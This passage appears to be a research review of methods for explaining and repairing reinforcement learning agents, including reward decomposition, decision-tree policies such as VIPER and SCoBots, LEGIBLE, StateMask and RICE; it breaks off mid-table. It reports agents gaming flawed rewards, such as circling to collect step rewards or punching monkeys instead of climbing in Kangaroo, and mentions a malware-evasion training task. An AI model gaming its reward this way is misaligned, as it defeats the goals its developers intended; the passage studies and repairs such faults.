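The second problem was that the agent's predicted values for crashing sometimes rose above zero after it had learned to land, even though crashing can only lose points. The team capped the training targets for this component at zero and penalised positive predictions. This kept the values negative and made them easier to interpret, but it did not improve the agent's flying.

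In the third case, the walker stood still early in training. Its predictions for forward progress were near zero, and the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving. A random policy falls much more often than it walks, so the agent had learned to avoid falling before it learned that walking was worthwhile. The team started the weight on the falling penalty at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Across ten trials, this significantly increased forward progress in the first 200,000 training steps. Researchers who favour readable policies have also repaired an agent in the Atari game Kangaroo by changing its reward.

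In the first and third cases, the component values pointed to a specific change, and that change had the intended effect. But both agents eventually learned good policies without these repairs, and the experts who designed the tools made the diagnoses themselves. The study doesn't compare them with developers who had only the total score. Benchmarks with deliberately broken agents could provide that comparison.

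### Costs and limits of decomposition

Learning several values is harder than learning one, so MacGlashan and colleagues tested SAC-D against ordinary SAC on eight simulated control tasks. A naive version did significantly worse. The best version, which used a method called CAGrad to keep a large error in one component from disrupting the others, scored slightly higher than SAC overall, though its results varied more. Without CAGrad, SAC-D did much worse than SAC on a simulated four-legged robot, where episodes seldom ended early and the few that did caused very large errors. But CAGrad made training much slower. On the harder walking task, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad 26.

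MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reward with several components and that they studied only rewards whose components are added together. Newer work tries to supply components where none are given. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model rewrite a single reward function as several named parts. *IR³* (2026) splits the output of a neural network reward into contributions from features that people can inspect.

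They also warn that the values apply only to the current policy. In the gap example, a weight of 1.1 makes waiting the better choice now, but doesn't show what the robot would do after retraining. The values are also the agent's estimates, which may be wrong.

Decomposing a reward can't reveal what the reward leaves out. The traffic-light controller's reward omits the length of the queues, so no way of splitting it will yield a component for queue length. In CoinRun, the coin is the reward's only component, so the reward can't be split at all.

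### Diagnosing the training run

Other faults lie in the code that trains the agent. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, built a tool that looks for symptoms of these faults while training is under way. It records the agent's actions, rewards, states and network weights, and compares them with what normally happens when learning goes well. For instance:

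- An agent's choices should be varied at first and then become more consistent, so RLExplorer warns if their variety grows or stays flat early in training.
- The rate of random exploration should fall gradually, so the tool warns about a sudden drop.
- Many agents keep a second copy of their network as a stable reference, and the tool checks that the program updates this copy when it should.
- The tool tries random actions in the environment and warns if they easily earn the maximum reward.

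Each warning explains the likely cause and suggests a remedy.

The test of RLExplorer used faulty programs with accepted solutions from the programming site Stack Overflow. A search of 426 candidate posts yielded 11 reproducible programs with 12 known faults. RLExplorer diagnosed 10 of them. It missed an activation function omitted from a network and an incorrect calculation of discounted rewards, though in the latter case it did warn that learning was going badly. It increased running time by an average of 16%.

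This is encouraging for common coding mistakes, but nine of the 11 programs trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart, one of the simplest tasks in the field. The tool also warned about problems that the posts didn't mention. The team judged most of these warnings relevant to the main fault but did not systematically measure how often the tool gives false warnings.

Fifteen practitioners tried to diagnose five faults planted in a program, with the faulty places marked. They diagnosed an average of 0.87 faults in 15 minutes by hand, then another 3.13 in 10 minutes with RLExplorer. Everyone worked by hand first, so greater familiarity with the program may explain part of the improvement.

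The fault in Lunar Lander was that the observations did not contain enough information to predict what comes next. RLExplorer does not check for this, but Bouchoucha and colleagues suggest such a check as a possible addition. The tool can also miss wrong rewards, since training on them may look normal.

### Automated reward design

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Eureka uses a language model, GPT-4, to design the rewards. In each of five rounds, the model writes 16 reward functions, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

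Component-level information is still useful when reward design is automated. Eureka's model is given the value of each reward component over the course of training. When the team gave it only the task score, average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. They attribute the drop to the score not showing why a reward works or fails. The newer *RF-Agent* (2026) also gives its model separate values for each component.

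It is less clear whether the language model needs a diagnosis of the particular fault. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to find keys and open doors in small grid worlds. One generated reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles to collect them. The paper's system looks for high reward with a low success rate, then gives the language model a probable diagnosis. On one task, agents trained with the revised rewards succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 11.5% when the model received only the numbers.

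Most of that gain came from general knowledge of common faults. A model given a fixed list of these faults, with no diagnosis of the current agent, achieved 70.7%. Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the same advice before their first attempt and measured how much revision added on two tasks. The change ranged from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

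A wrong diagnosis can also do harm. Wang and colleagues applied the system to simulated running robots, but these tasks had no criterion for success, so the recorded success rate was always zero. The system reported reward hacking in every round, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward in response.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on SAC-D, tested how much a person still contributes to reward design. They wanted an agent that could win races in the video game Gran Turismo 7 while driving fairly. This is hard to measure, so they did without the numerical measure of success that Eureka requires. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions and a program trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents' driving and chose the best, and one of the researchers commented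 on it.

In ten runs of the whole process, every final agent kept its collisions and time off the track within limits based on the performance of GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent. Three also had a better average finishing place than GT Sophy. When a language model's summary replaced the researcher's comments, only three of the ten agents stayed within the limits and one finished ahead of GT Sophy. The comparison may exaggerate the need for a person, because the model was prompted not to judge whether any behaviour was good or bad. Both language models are also far weaker than those available in late 2026.

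The researcher watched the agent and described its behaviour, while the language model worked out which part of the reward to change. This weakens the case for having people trace faults to the reward themselves, but someone still had to recognise bad driving. The language model was also poor at setting the weights. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found that adjusting only the weights could make nearly all of its reward functions, even the unsuccessful ones, agree closely with the best one. When they retrained agents on two unsuccessful rewards with adjusted weights, one improved, while the other finished in better places but collided more often. The prompts included the total reward from each component but not how much each component influenced the agent's decisions, so the study doesn't show whether influence scores would help a model choose better weights.

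## The case for policies that people can read and edit

A developer who corrects a reward still has to retrain a neural network and then judge it by its behavior. Some researchers prefer to make the policy itself readable. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) made an early case for this by writing policies as programs in a small special-purpose language. The method first trains a network, then searches for a program that behaves like it. In a racing simulator, the programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to conditions not seen in training.

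If the program people read is also the one that drives the car, the explanation can't misdescribe the policy, because they are the same thing. A developer can also repair a fault by changing the line that causes it. The case for readable policies depends on whether they perform well enough to use and stay short enough to read.

### VIPER

Much of this work uses decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no tests that end in an action. A tree for the delivery robot might first test for a drop within half a metre, and stop the robot if there is one. Otherwise it might test whether the destination is to the left, and so on. If the robot stops too late at staircases, a developer can find the first test and change half a metre to a metre.

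Decision trees are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a network first and then distil it, which means training a tree to imitate it. Their algorithm, VIPER, works in rounds:

1. The network plays some episodes in the first round, and the latest tree plays them in later rounds.
2. VIPER records which action the network would choose in each state that came up.
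3. It draws a sample from all the states collected so far, favouring critical states.
4. It fits a new tree to this sample.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree. The tree has to play for itself because its small mistakes lead to states that the network never visits, and it needs to learn what to do there. The weight of each state in the sample is

weight = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V is the network's expected return from that state. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same as the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS. The staircase with an importance of 50 is therefore 100 times as likely to enter the sample as the junction with an importance of 0.5. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and final actions) for a perfect score, while an older method without the weights needed 7,967.

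Trees appeal to Bastani and colleagues mainly because software can prove things about them. They made a toy version of Pong in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that scored perfectly in 50 test episodes. A solver then searched for any starting position and speed, within set limits, that would let the ball past the paddle, and found one. If the ball starts close to one side, the paddle can jitter back and forth and let it through.

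Bastani and colleagues examined this case and found that they could fix it by either adding a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that region or lengthening the paddle from eight units to nine. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, which 50 perfect episodes could not establish. However, the original network did not make this mistake, so distillation probably introduced it. The proof also requires an exact model of the game, which the team did not have for Atari Pong.

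A perfect score also hid a problem in another task, balancing a pole on a cart. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, and neither the network nor the tree reliably settled with the pole upright. The team instead distilled a tree from a conventional controller and proved that the new tree was stable near the upright position.

### SCoBots

A tree is only readable if its tests are about things that people recognise, and a test on the brightness of one pixel would tell a developer very little. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore built agents, called SCoBots, that turn the screen into familiar concepts before choosing an action. They build each agent in four steps:

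1. A detector lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, previous position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations from these properties, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from the objects and relations.
4. VIPER distils this network into a decision tree, which then plays the game.

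In the Atari game Skiing, for example, one tree steers right when the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. A developer can delete objects, relations or actions that the agent shouldn't use, or add a reward defined using the relations.

### The enemy paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The SCoBots learned to play it well, averaging 17.2 out of a possible 21 points. But when Delfosse and colleagues read the tree, they found that it chose actions by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

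This works because the game moves the enemy's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay. The team let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions every ten frames, and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

To test their reading of the policy, Delfosse and colleagues hid the enemy paddle from the agents but left it in play. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary deep agents, which learn from pixels. Performance also fell when the enemy stayed visible but stopped moving after it returned the ball, which suggests that the first drop was not just confusion over a missing object. Saliency maps of the deep agents had marked both paddles and the ball as important, so they did not reveal the problem.

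The repair was to delete the enemy from the list of objects and train a new agent without it. This agent could play whether or not the enemy was visible. Its average score in the ordinary game was 17.5, almost the same as before, so someone looking only at return would have noticed neither the fault nor the repair. Adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the enemy.

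This is the best case so far for readable policies, because people had studied Pong agents for years without reporting this shortcut. Bastani and colleagues do not list the enemy's paddle among the inputs to their Atari Pong decision tree, so their tree could not have used the shortcut.

### Repairing the reward in Kangaroo and Skiing

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. She also earns points for punching monkeys, and the SCoBots learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch them. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving in the right direction along each floor and for moving upwards. The repaired agent completed the level every time, and its average score rose from 2,777 to 4,050, so staying on the bottom floor was apparently not the best way to earn points.

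Kangaroo is weaker evidence for the value of readability than Pong, since anyone watching the agent could see that it never climbed. The added reward also indicated which way to go on each floor, so the developers supplied much of the solution.

The game Skiing shows that a readable reward can still be wrong. The game gives a large bonus at the end for passing between pairs of flags, and agents struggle to connect this bonus with their earlier actions. Researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the flags, but the agent stopped between them. After they added a reward for speed, the average score improved from −23,004 to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for people.

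The Pong and Kangaroo repairs changed the inputs or the reward, after which the agent had to be retrained. In toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues instead edited the tree itself.

### Simpler games

A readable policy can still contain shortcuts that nobody has noticed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested trained agents on altered versions of Atari games. Most of the changes made the games easier. For example, one version of Freeway stops all the cars on the road that the player's chicken has to cross.

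More than 120 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version. Their average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the games, while the agents mostly did worse. IMPALA, the strongest of the deep agents, lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15 games. SCoBots lost less than 30% in nine of them, and across a wider set of changes they had the smallest overall drop of any agent, 20%.

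Colour changes barely affected SCoBots and other agents that work from lists of objects. But these agents did badly on most changes to gameplay, which suggests that many shortcuts remain. IMPALA still scored above expert humans on average in the altered games, so the most readable agent was not the best to deploy. Blüml and colleagues measured these failures but did not repair them, so it isn't known how many a developer could find by reading the trees.

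### Hand-supplied concepts and near-perfect detectors

SCoBots depend on people to choose the concepts. For example, Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that a list of objects does not describe the maze that the agent has to find a path through in Ms. Pac-Man. Leaving out the relations made the tree-based agents worse in six of nine games. A neural network can work out a distance from two positions, but a tree that tests one number at a time needs many tests just to approximate it.

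Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this dependence in *GRAIL* by having the agent learn what relations mean. For example, "left of the ladder" is useful in Kangaroo only if the player is on the same floor as the ladder, whereas height doesn't matter for "left of" in the submarine game Seaquest. A language model supplies a general definition of "left of", and training then adjusts it to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.

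GRAIL's agents matched or outperformed agents with hand-made concepts in simplified versions of three Atari games. The full games involved a trade-off between earning reward and achieving the game's larger goal. Learned concepts also make the policy harder to read. In Skiing, the skier has to steer in advance, so the learned meaning of "left of" covered a diagonal area above each flag. A developer who took the words literally would misread the rule. GRAIL also combines its readable rules with a neural network, which leaves part of the policy unreadable.

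Errors in the object detector are a separate problem. Delfosse and colleagues mostly took object positions from the game's memory, a nearly perfect source that a robot with a camera doesn't have. They also trained with simulated errors, in which the detector missed objects 5% of the time and misplaced them by a few pixels. Performance held up in every game except Kangaroo. But this test used the neural networks from step three, not the final trees, and real detectors may fail less randomly. If a detector consistently misses black cars, the agent may hit them even though the tree's rule for avoiding cars looks correct.

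### Large trees

VIPER's tree for Atari Pong has 769 nodes, and its tree for a simulated running robot has 9,757. If the Pong tree were evenly balanced, each decision would take only about nine tests, which is easy to follow. But a developer who doesn't know where the fault is would have to check all 385 leaves. A tree can therefore be useful for explaining a failure that has already happened but poor for finding new ones.

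Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that VIPER's trees have too many rules to be interpretable. Their alternative, INTERPRETER, limits the tree's size and turns it into a short Python program. It also allows tests on the difference between two numbers, such as the player's current and previous positions. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games and came close in the other two, and the team could correct faults by editing the code. The method failed on two simulated robots that had to walk or hop. The team also found that VIPER's weighting made no difference to the performance of trees of a given size on the original Atari Pong, though they used different trees and networks from Bastani and colleagues.

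Trees aren't always the most readable choice, either. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) cite an argument that a very deep tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. They distilled about 40,000 policies of different kinds and wrote them out as plain sequences of operations. They used the time a program takes to compute an action to estimate how hard it is to follow one decision, and the program's size to estimate how hard it is to read the whole policy. No kind of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance across all tasks. These measures are consistent and easy to compute, but they don't show whether a person could find a fault in the policy.

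### LEGIBLE

One way to avoid large trees is to make only part of the policy readable. LEGIBLE, the method in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025), keeps the neural network and extracts rules that describe some of its decisions. It then uses those rules to look for situations that the agent handles badly.

LEGIBLE begins by recording 600 episodes. A rule-learning program then searches them for conditions under which the agent takes a particular action or avoids it (gives it the lowest Q-value). The program favours inputs that seem to matter to the agent's decisions and discards rules that are less than 90% accurate or apply less than 1% of the time. One rule from a Pac-Man agent was roughly "don't go north if there is a wall to the north".

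A person then supplies symmetries of the game. Pac-Man's maze works the same way in every direction, so LEGIBLE can rotate the rule by 90 degrees to get "don't go east if there is a wall to the east", and likewise for south and west.

Finally, LEGIBLE enforces the whole set of rules while the agent plays. Suppose there is a wall to the east and the agent's Q-values are 12 for east and 11 for south, with the others lower. Without the rule, Pac-Man walks into the wall and loses a point for the wasted step. LEGIBLE blocks east, so Pac-Man goes south. Other rules require an action, and LEGIBLE enforces such a rule if no other rule requiring an action applies.

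If the average return rises significantly, LEGIBLE counts this as a weakness. The explanation is that the agent has learned the rule about walls to the north but hasn't fully learned it for other directions. Tappler and colleagues confirmed that enforcing a slightly longer version of the wall rule in all directions increased return in two Pac-Man levels. The agents had learned related rules for other directions, but with unnecessary extra conditions.

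The team tested LEGIBLE on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, with five trained agents for each. In the driving tasks, the symmetries swapped left and right lane changes or applied a rule about one nearby car to another. The team compared LEGIBLE with random rules of similar length and number, which used values from the extracted rules but not the symmetries, and with the original agents trained for twice as long.

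| Environment | Rule sets that revealed a weakness | Random sets that did | Return of original agent | Return with doubled training | Return with LEGIBLE's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 13% | 1% | 1,023.6 | 1,018.4 | 1,268.9 |
| Small, no capsules | 11% | 3% | 450.6 | 447.9 | 635.7 |
| Medium | 8% | 4% | 1,339.6 | 1,371.4 | 1,601.1 |
| Medium, no capsules | 9% | 0% | 840.9 | 789.4 | 1,050.2 |
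| Original size | 16% | 0% | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 |
| Original size, no capsules | 14% | 3% | 784.8 | 796.4 | 1,194.8 |
| Highway | 5% | 14% | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 |
| Highway-fast | 12% | 20% | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Merge | 16% | 24% | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Roundabout | 11% | 6% | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |

LEGIBLE's rules revealed weaknesses more often than random rules in eight of the 11 environments, including every Pac-Man level. Random rules did better in highway, highway-fast and merge. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the symmetries may not fit these tasks well, or that the agents already generalise across the symmetries and have other faults that random rules happen to expose. They see this as a reason to try search methods, which researchers already use to test agents. Up to 5% of useless rule sets would pass the test for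 a significant gain by chance, so the 5% for highway is weak evidence on its own.

The improvements in return are more convincing. LEGIBLE combined the rule sets that worked, usually two to five, and the combination raised return more than doubling the training did in every environment. On highway-fast, average return rose from 48.1 to 193.8, compared with 74.3 after doubling the training. The Pac-Man agents gained between 20% and 52%, while doubling the training hardly changed their scores. The study doesn't show what would have happened if the developers had built the same symmetries into training, for instance by showing the agent rotated mazes.

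LEGIBLE also depends on the reward being correct, because it keeps only rules that increase return. A rule that stopped the traffic-light controller from switching its signals back and forth would lower the controller's return, so LEGIBLE would reject it. In CoinRun's training levels, a rule to head for the coin would make little difference to return, because the agent already reaches the coin by going right.

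### xSRL

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) summarises a whole policy as a graph. Each node is a group of similar states, labelled with a description in English, the expected reward and the expected risk of breaking a safety rule. The arrows show which actions the agent takes and where they lead. On a simulated navigation task, a developer can see from the graph where the agent runs a high risk of hitting an obstacle.

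The patch is a shield that monitors the agent as it acts. If the estimated risk of the agent's chosen action exceeds a threshold, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead. This avoids retraining the original agent but requires training the safety policy. Shefin and colleagues then attacked the agents by forcing harmful actions in high-risk states. The attack made the unpatched agent much less safe but had little effect on the best of the patched agents.

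The graph is less reliable as a description of the policy. It predicted 63.4% of the original agent's actions, but only 32% to 34% of the patched agents' actions. In a study with 270 people, those who saw the graph with reward and risk values answered 77.4% of questions about patched agents correctly, compared with 73.7% for those who saw it without the values. Both groups scored 60.4% on unpatched agents under attack, the ones that need repair. The shield uses the risk estimates directly, so it doesn't depend on anyone reading the graph.

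## The case for automatic repair from critical states

Some researchers would go further than xSRL's shield and automate the whole repair. If a program can find the few steps that determine whether an episode succeeds, it can return the agent to those steps and train it there. The explanation is then a list of steps for another program to use, so it doesn't need to be clear to a person.

Automatic repair from critical states could save a lot of training. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 moves on each trip and usually fails because of one bad turn near the end. If training always starts at the depot, nearly all of it covers moves the robot already makes well. People can point out the bad turn, as users did for the Super Mario agent, but someone has to do this for every fault.

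### StateMask

Guo and colleagues introduced an early method, EDGE, in 2021. It collects episodes, fits a statistical model that predicts the final reward from the steps, and uses this model to estimate how much each step contributed. It works poorly on long episodes. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues add that methods of this kind depend on the quality of the collected episodes and can't evaluate states that don't appear in them.

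Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, find critical steps by interfering with the agent as it plays. They train a second network, called a mask, that looks at each state and outputs 0 or 1. If the output is 0, the agent acts as usual. If it is 1, a random action replaces the agent's choice. The mask learns by reinforcement learning to make the following difference as small as possible:

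| return of the masked agent − return of the original agent |

A mask that never replaced an action would make this difference zero, so the method also encourages replacements. After training, a state's importance is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action there. In Pong, for example, random moves do no harm while the ball is flying towards the opponent, but the agent's choice of move matters a great deal when the ball is about to reach its paddle.

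HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's Q-values, but StateMask requires only the agent's observations and the actions it would take in response. StateMask also needs a simulator, since random actions could be dangerous in the real world, for example on a road. Across ten games, from balancing a pole to StarCraft II, the masked agents' returns differed from those of the original agents by 5.2% on average and by 15.0% at most.

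To check whether the mask had found the right steps, the team used a test from EDGE. They took the most important steps in an episode and found the longest unbroken run among them. Then they replayed the episode up to that run, forced random actions until the run ended, and let the agent finish. The result is a fidelity score:

fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

Here d is the size of the change in the episode's reward, d_max is the largest change possible, l is the number of steps in the run, and L is the number of steps in the whole episode. Suppose a game lasts 1,000 steps and gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so d_max is 2. If random actions over 100 steps change the reward by 1 on average, the score is log(0.5) − log(0.1), or 1.61. If they change it by 0.2, the score is 0, because a tenth of the episode accounts for a tenth of the possible change.

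StateMask scored higher than EDGE and two methods based on the agent's value estimates in all ten games. However, the score measures how much random actions matter, which is almost the same thing the mask learns to find. It doesn't measure whether the agent could have done better.

Cheng and colleagues also used the critical steps to attack agents and to repair them. Attacking the Pong agent at 10% of its steps cut its win rate by 84.9 percentage points. Restarting training from critical steps raised it by only 1.9 points, and the largest gain among the three games reported alongside it was 2.4. The Pong agent had little room to improve because it already won about 91% of its rounds, but the contrast still suggests that finding where an agent is vulnerable doesn't necessarily show where it can improve.

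### RICE

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, developed this restart into a fuller repair method. They began by making the mask easier to train. They assume that in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own choice. Replacing actions can then only lower the return, so the mask can simply try to keep the return as high as possible. It earns a small bonus, α, for each action it replaces:

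mask's reward = ordinary reward + α × (1 if it replaces the action, 0 if not)

This version took 16.8% less time to train on average and had similar fidelity scores.

The assumption is most likely to fail in the states where the agent most needs repair. Suppose the delivery robot always rolls on at the top of a staircase, for a return of −40, when stopping would give 10. Choosing between the two at random would give −15 on average. RICE's mask maximises return, so it will replace the robot's action with a random one at the staircase, and RICE will mark the staircase as unimportant. The original StateMask objective penalises any change in return, including this improvement, so it would tend to keep the robot's action and mark the staircase as critical. This may be why StateMask reports less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents when the mask maximises return directly.

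RICE uses the mask to decide where training episodes start:

1. With a set probability, usually 25% or 50%, the agent plays an episode, the mask picks out its most critical state, and the simulator returns to that state. Otherwise, the episode starts in the ordinary way.
2. The agent plays on from there. It earns the usual reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.
3. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the policy.

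The ordinary starts are meant to keep the agent from overfitting to the critical states. The bonus encourages it to try something other than the behavior that got it stuck. To compute the bonus, one network with fixed random weights turns each state into a set of numbers, and another network learns to predict those numbers. The bonus depends on the prediction error, which is large for states the agent has rarely visited and shrinks as they become familiar, so the bonus fades over time.

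### The performance bound

The RICE team supports the method with an upper bound on how far the repaired agent can be from the best possible one:

gap ≤ ε / (β(1 − γ)²) × the largest value of d\*(s) / d̂(s)

The gap is the difference in return between the optimal policy and the repaired policy from ordinary starting states. ε is an upper bound on how much the repaired policy could still gain, on average, by changing a single action. β is the share of episodes that start from critical states, and γ is the discount factor. d\*(s) measures how often the optimal policy visits state s, and d̂(s) measures how often RICE selects s as a critical state. The bound is tighter if RICE often selects the states that the optimal policy visits.

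The team argues that choosing critical states is equivalent to drawing states from a better policy than the agent's own. They then assume that a better policy always covers the optimal policy's states at least as well as a worse one, and illustrate this with an example that has only two states. The assumption can fail in larger environments. In the treasure game, an agent that always takes the small treasure earns 1. An agent that heads for the large treasure half the time but falls into a pit on the way, and otherwise takes the small one, averages −2. Only this worse agent visits the states that an optimal agent would pass through on the way to the large treasure. The proof also assumes that a state's importance rises with the Q-value of the agent's action, though an action can matter a lot in a state where every outcome is bad.

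Even if the assumptions hold, the bound can be too loose to guarantee anything. With γ at 0.99, β at 0.25, ε at 0.01 and a largest ratio of 2, the bound on the gap is 800, but no policy can earn a return above 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

RICE also assumes that the agent already visits every state that an optimal policy would visit. The paper acknowledges that when this is far from true, the mask does not help and RICE amounts to ordinary exploration.

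### How much the explanation contributes

The best test of the explanation is to replace the critical states with random states from the agent's episodes and leave the rest of RICE unchanged. Cheng and colleagues did this in eight tasks. They also tried continuing ordinary training for longer, and restarting only from critical states without the exploration bonus, as StateMask does.

| Task | Before | Longer training | Critical states only | RICE with random states | RICE | Share of RICE's gain from random states |
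|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 | 86% |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 94% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 | 94% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 33% |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 | None |
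| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 | 21% |
| Malware evasion (%) | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 | 42% |

On the four simulated robots, the explanation contributed little. Restarting from random states gave 86% of RICE's gain in Hopper, and the remaining difference of 15 points is smaller than the random version's standard deviation of 39. Longer training without restarts gave 76% to 95% of the gain on these robots.

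The explanation mattered much more in the other four tasks. In driving, random states gave only 21% of the gain, less than longer training did. In network defence, random states made the agent worse. One likely reason is that a hopping robot repeats the same few movements, so almost any state is good practice, while a drive may depend on one lane change. In one failed drive, the mask highlighted the moment when the car cut across two lanes into another car's path. After the repair, the agent found another route and avoided the collision.

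Restarting only from critical states lowered the driving score from 10.3 to 7.6. The proposed explanation is overfitting, and results from the malware task support it. In that task, an agent alters malicious files to test whether a detector still catches them. The original agent evaded the detector in 33.8% of runs. After training only from critical states, it succeeded in 50.8% of runs that began at such states, but in only 36.2% of runs that began normally. Training from both critical and ordinary starting states raised the success rate in normal runs to 58.4%, and adding the exploration bonus raised it to 68.2%.

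The malware task also provides evidence against leaving people out, because its largest improvement came after people read the explanation and changed the reward. The agent sometimes repeated an action several times and received a similar reward each time, but the mask rated only the first repetition as important. This led the researchers to inspect the reward, which they found compared each altered file with the original file instead of the previous version, so redundant steps could earn as much as useful ones. They corrected this, tripled the intermediate rewards and trained a new agent, which evaded the detector in 72.0% of runs. RICE had reached 57.5% with the faulty reward.

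### Mistakes instead of importance

A critical state may offer nothing to learn. If the delivery robot already stops at the top of the staircase, the state is critical because a random action there could be disastrous, but the robot can't do any better. At a junction where turning left has a Q-value of 10 and turning right 9.5, the choice is unimportant, but a robot that always turns right could gain 0.5 by turning left instead. If it meets 20 such junctions on each trip, it could gain about 10 per trip. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest filtering out critical states where the policy has already settled on the best action.

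Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, look for mistakes directly. They define the "misleading level" of an action as

misleading level = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

where a is the action the agent took and a′ ranges over all the actions it could have taken. Stopping at the staircase has a level of 0, rolling on has a level of 50, and turning right at the junction has a level of 0.5. Liu and Zhu prove that if every action the agent might take has a level of 0, its policy is optimal for the given reward.

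This approach trains a copy that imitates the agent's recorded behaviour, then uses the copy's Q-values in place of the agent's own, estimating them by collecting new experience and the true reward. Inverse reinforcement learning produces the copy and also infers a reward function that would make the agent's behaviour optimal. Comparing this inferred reward with the true one gives a second explanation of what went wrong.

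Both explanations feed into the repair. The actions with the highest misleading levels carry a cost, and training keeps the total cost within a budget, which can be zero. The agent also trains on an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = r + θ × (r − r̂)

Here r is the true reward, r̂ is the inferred one, and θ is a learned weight that can vary by state and action. Suppose a drone keeps flying to a corner where the true reward is 0 and the inferred reward is 0.8. If θ is 1, the adjusted reward for the corner is −0.8, which pushes the drone away. An outer training loop adjusts θ to maximise the true return, while an inner loop trains the policy on the adjusted reward.

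Liu and Zhu tested the method on four simulated robots that received rewards only every 20 steps. On HalfCheetah, the average return rose from 383 to 716, compared with 456 for RICE and 548 for a method that learns an extra reward without explanations. Their method also had the highest return on the other three robots.

Most of the improvement came from the adjusted reward. It gave between 53% and 94% of the full gain when used alone, while penalising the located mistakes alone gave between 12% and 38%. Liu and Zhu write that penalising mistakes alone also beats RICE, but the averages they report for this method are slightly lower than RICE's on all four robots. The study is therefore stronger evidence for learning what is wrong with the agent's apparent goal than for locating individual mistakes.

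### Language models as error locators

A language model can look for mistakes without estimating any Q-values. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Yan and Yang, 2025) converts an agent's episodes into text and asks GPT-4o which states were critical and what the agent should have done there. In Pong, the instructions explain how the paddle catches the ball and tell the model to work out where the ball is going. When the agent meets one of these critical states again during training, the suggested action replaces its own. The language model also rewards the agent based on how well it acted.

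With both kinds of help, the average return rose from 0.3 to 0.8 in Pong and from 3,572 to 3,987 in Hopper. RICE stayed at 0.3 in Pong and reached 3,756 in Hopper.

Tan and colleagues separated the choice of states from the reward. The following results leave out the suggested actions.

| Who chooses the states | What rewards the agent there | Pong | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
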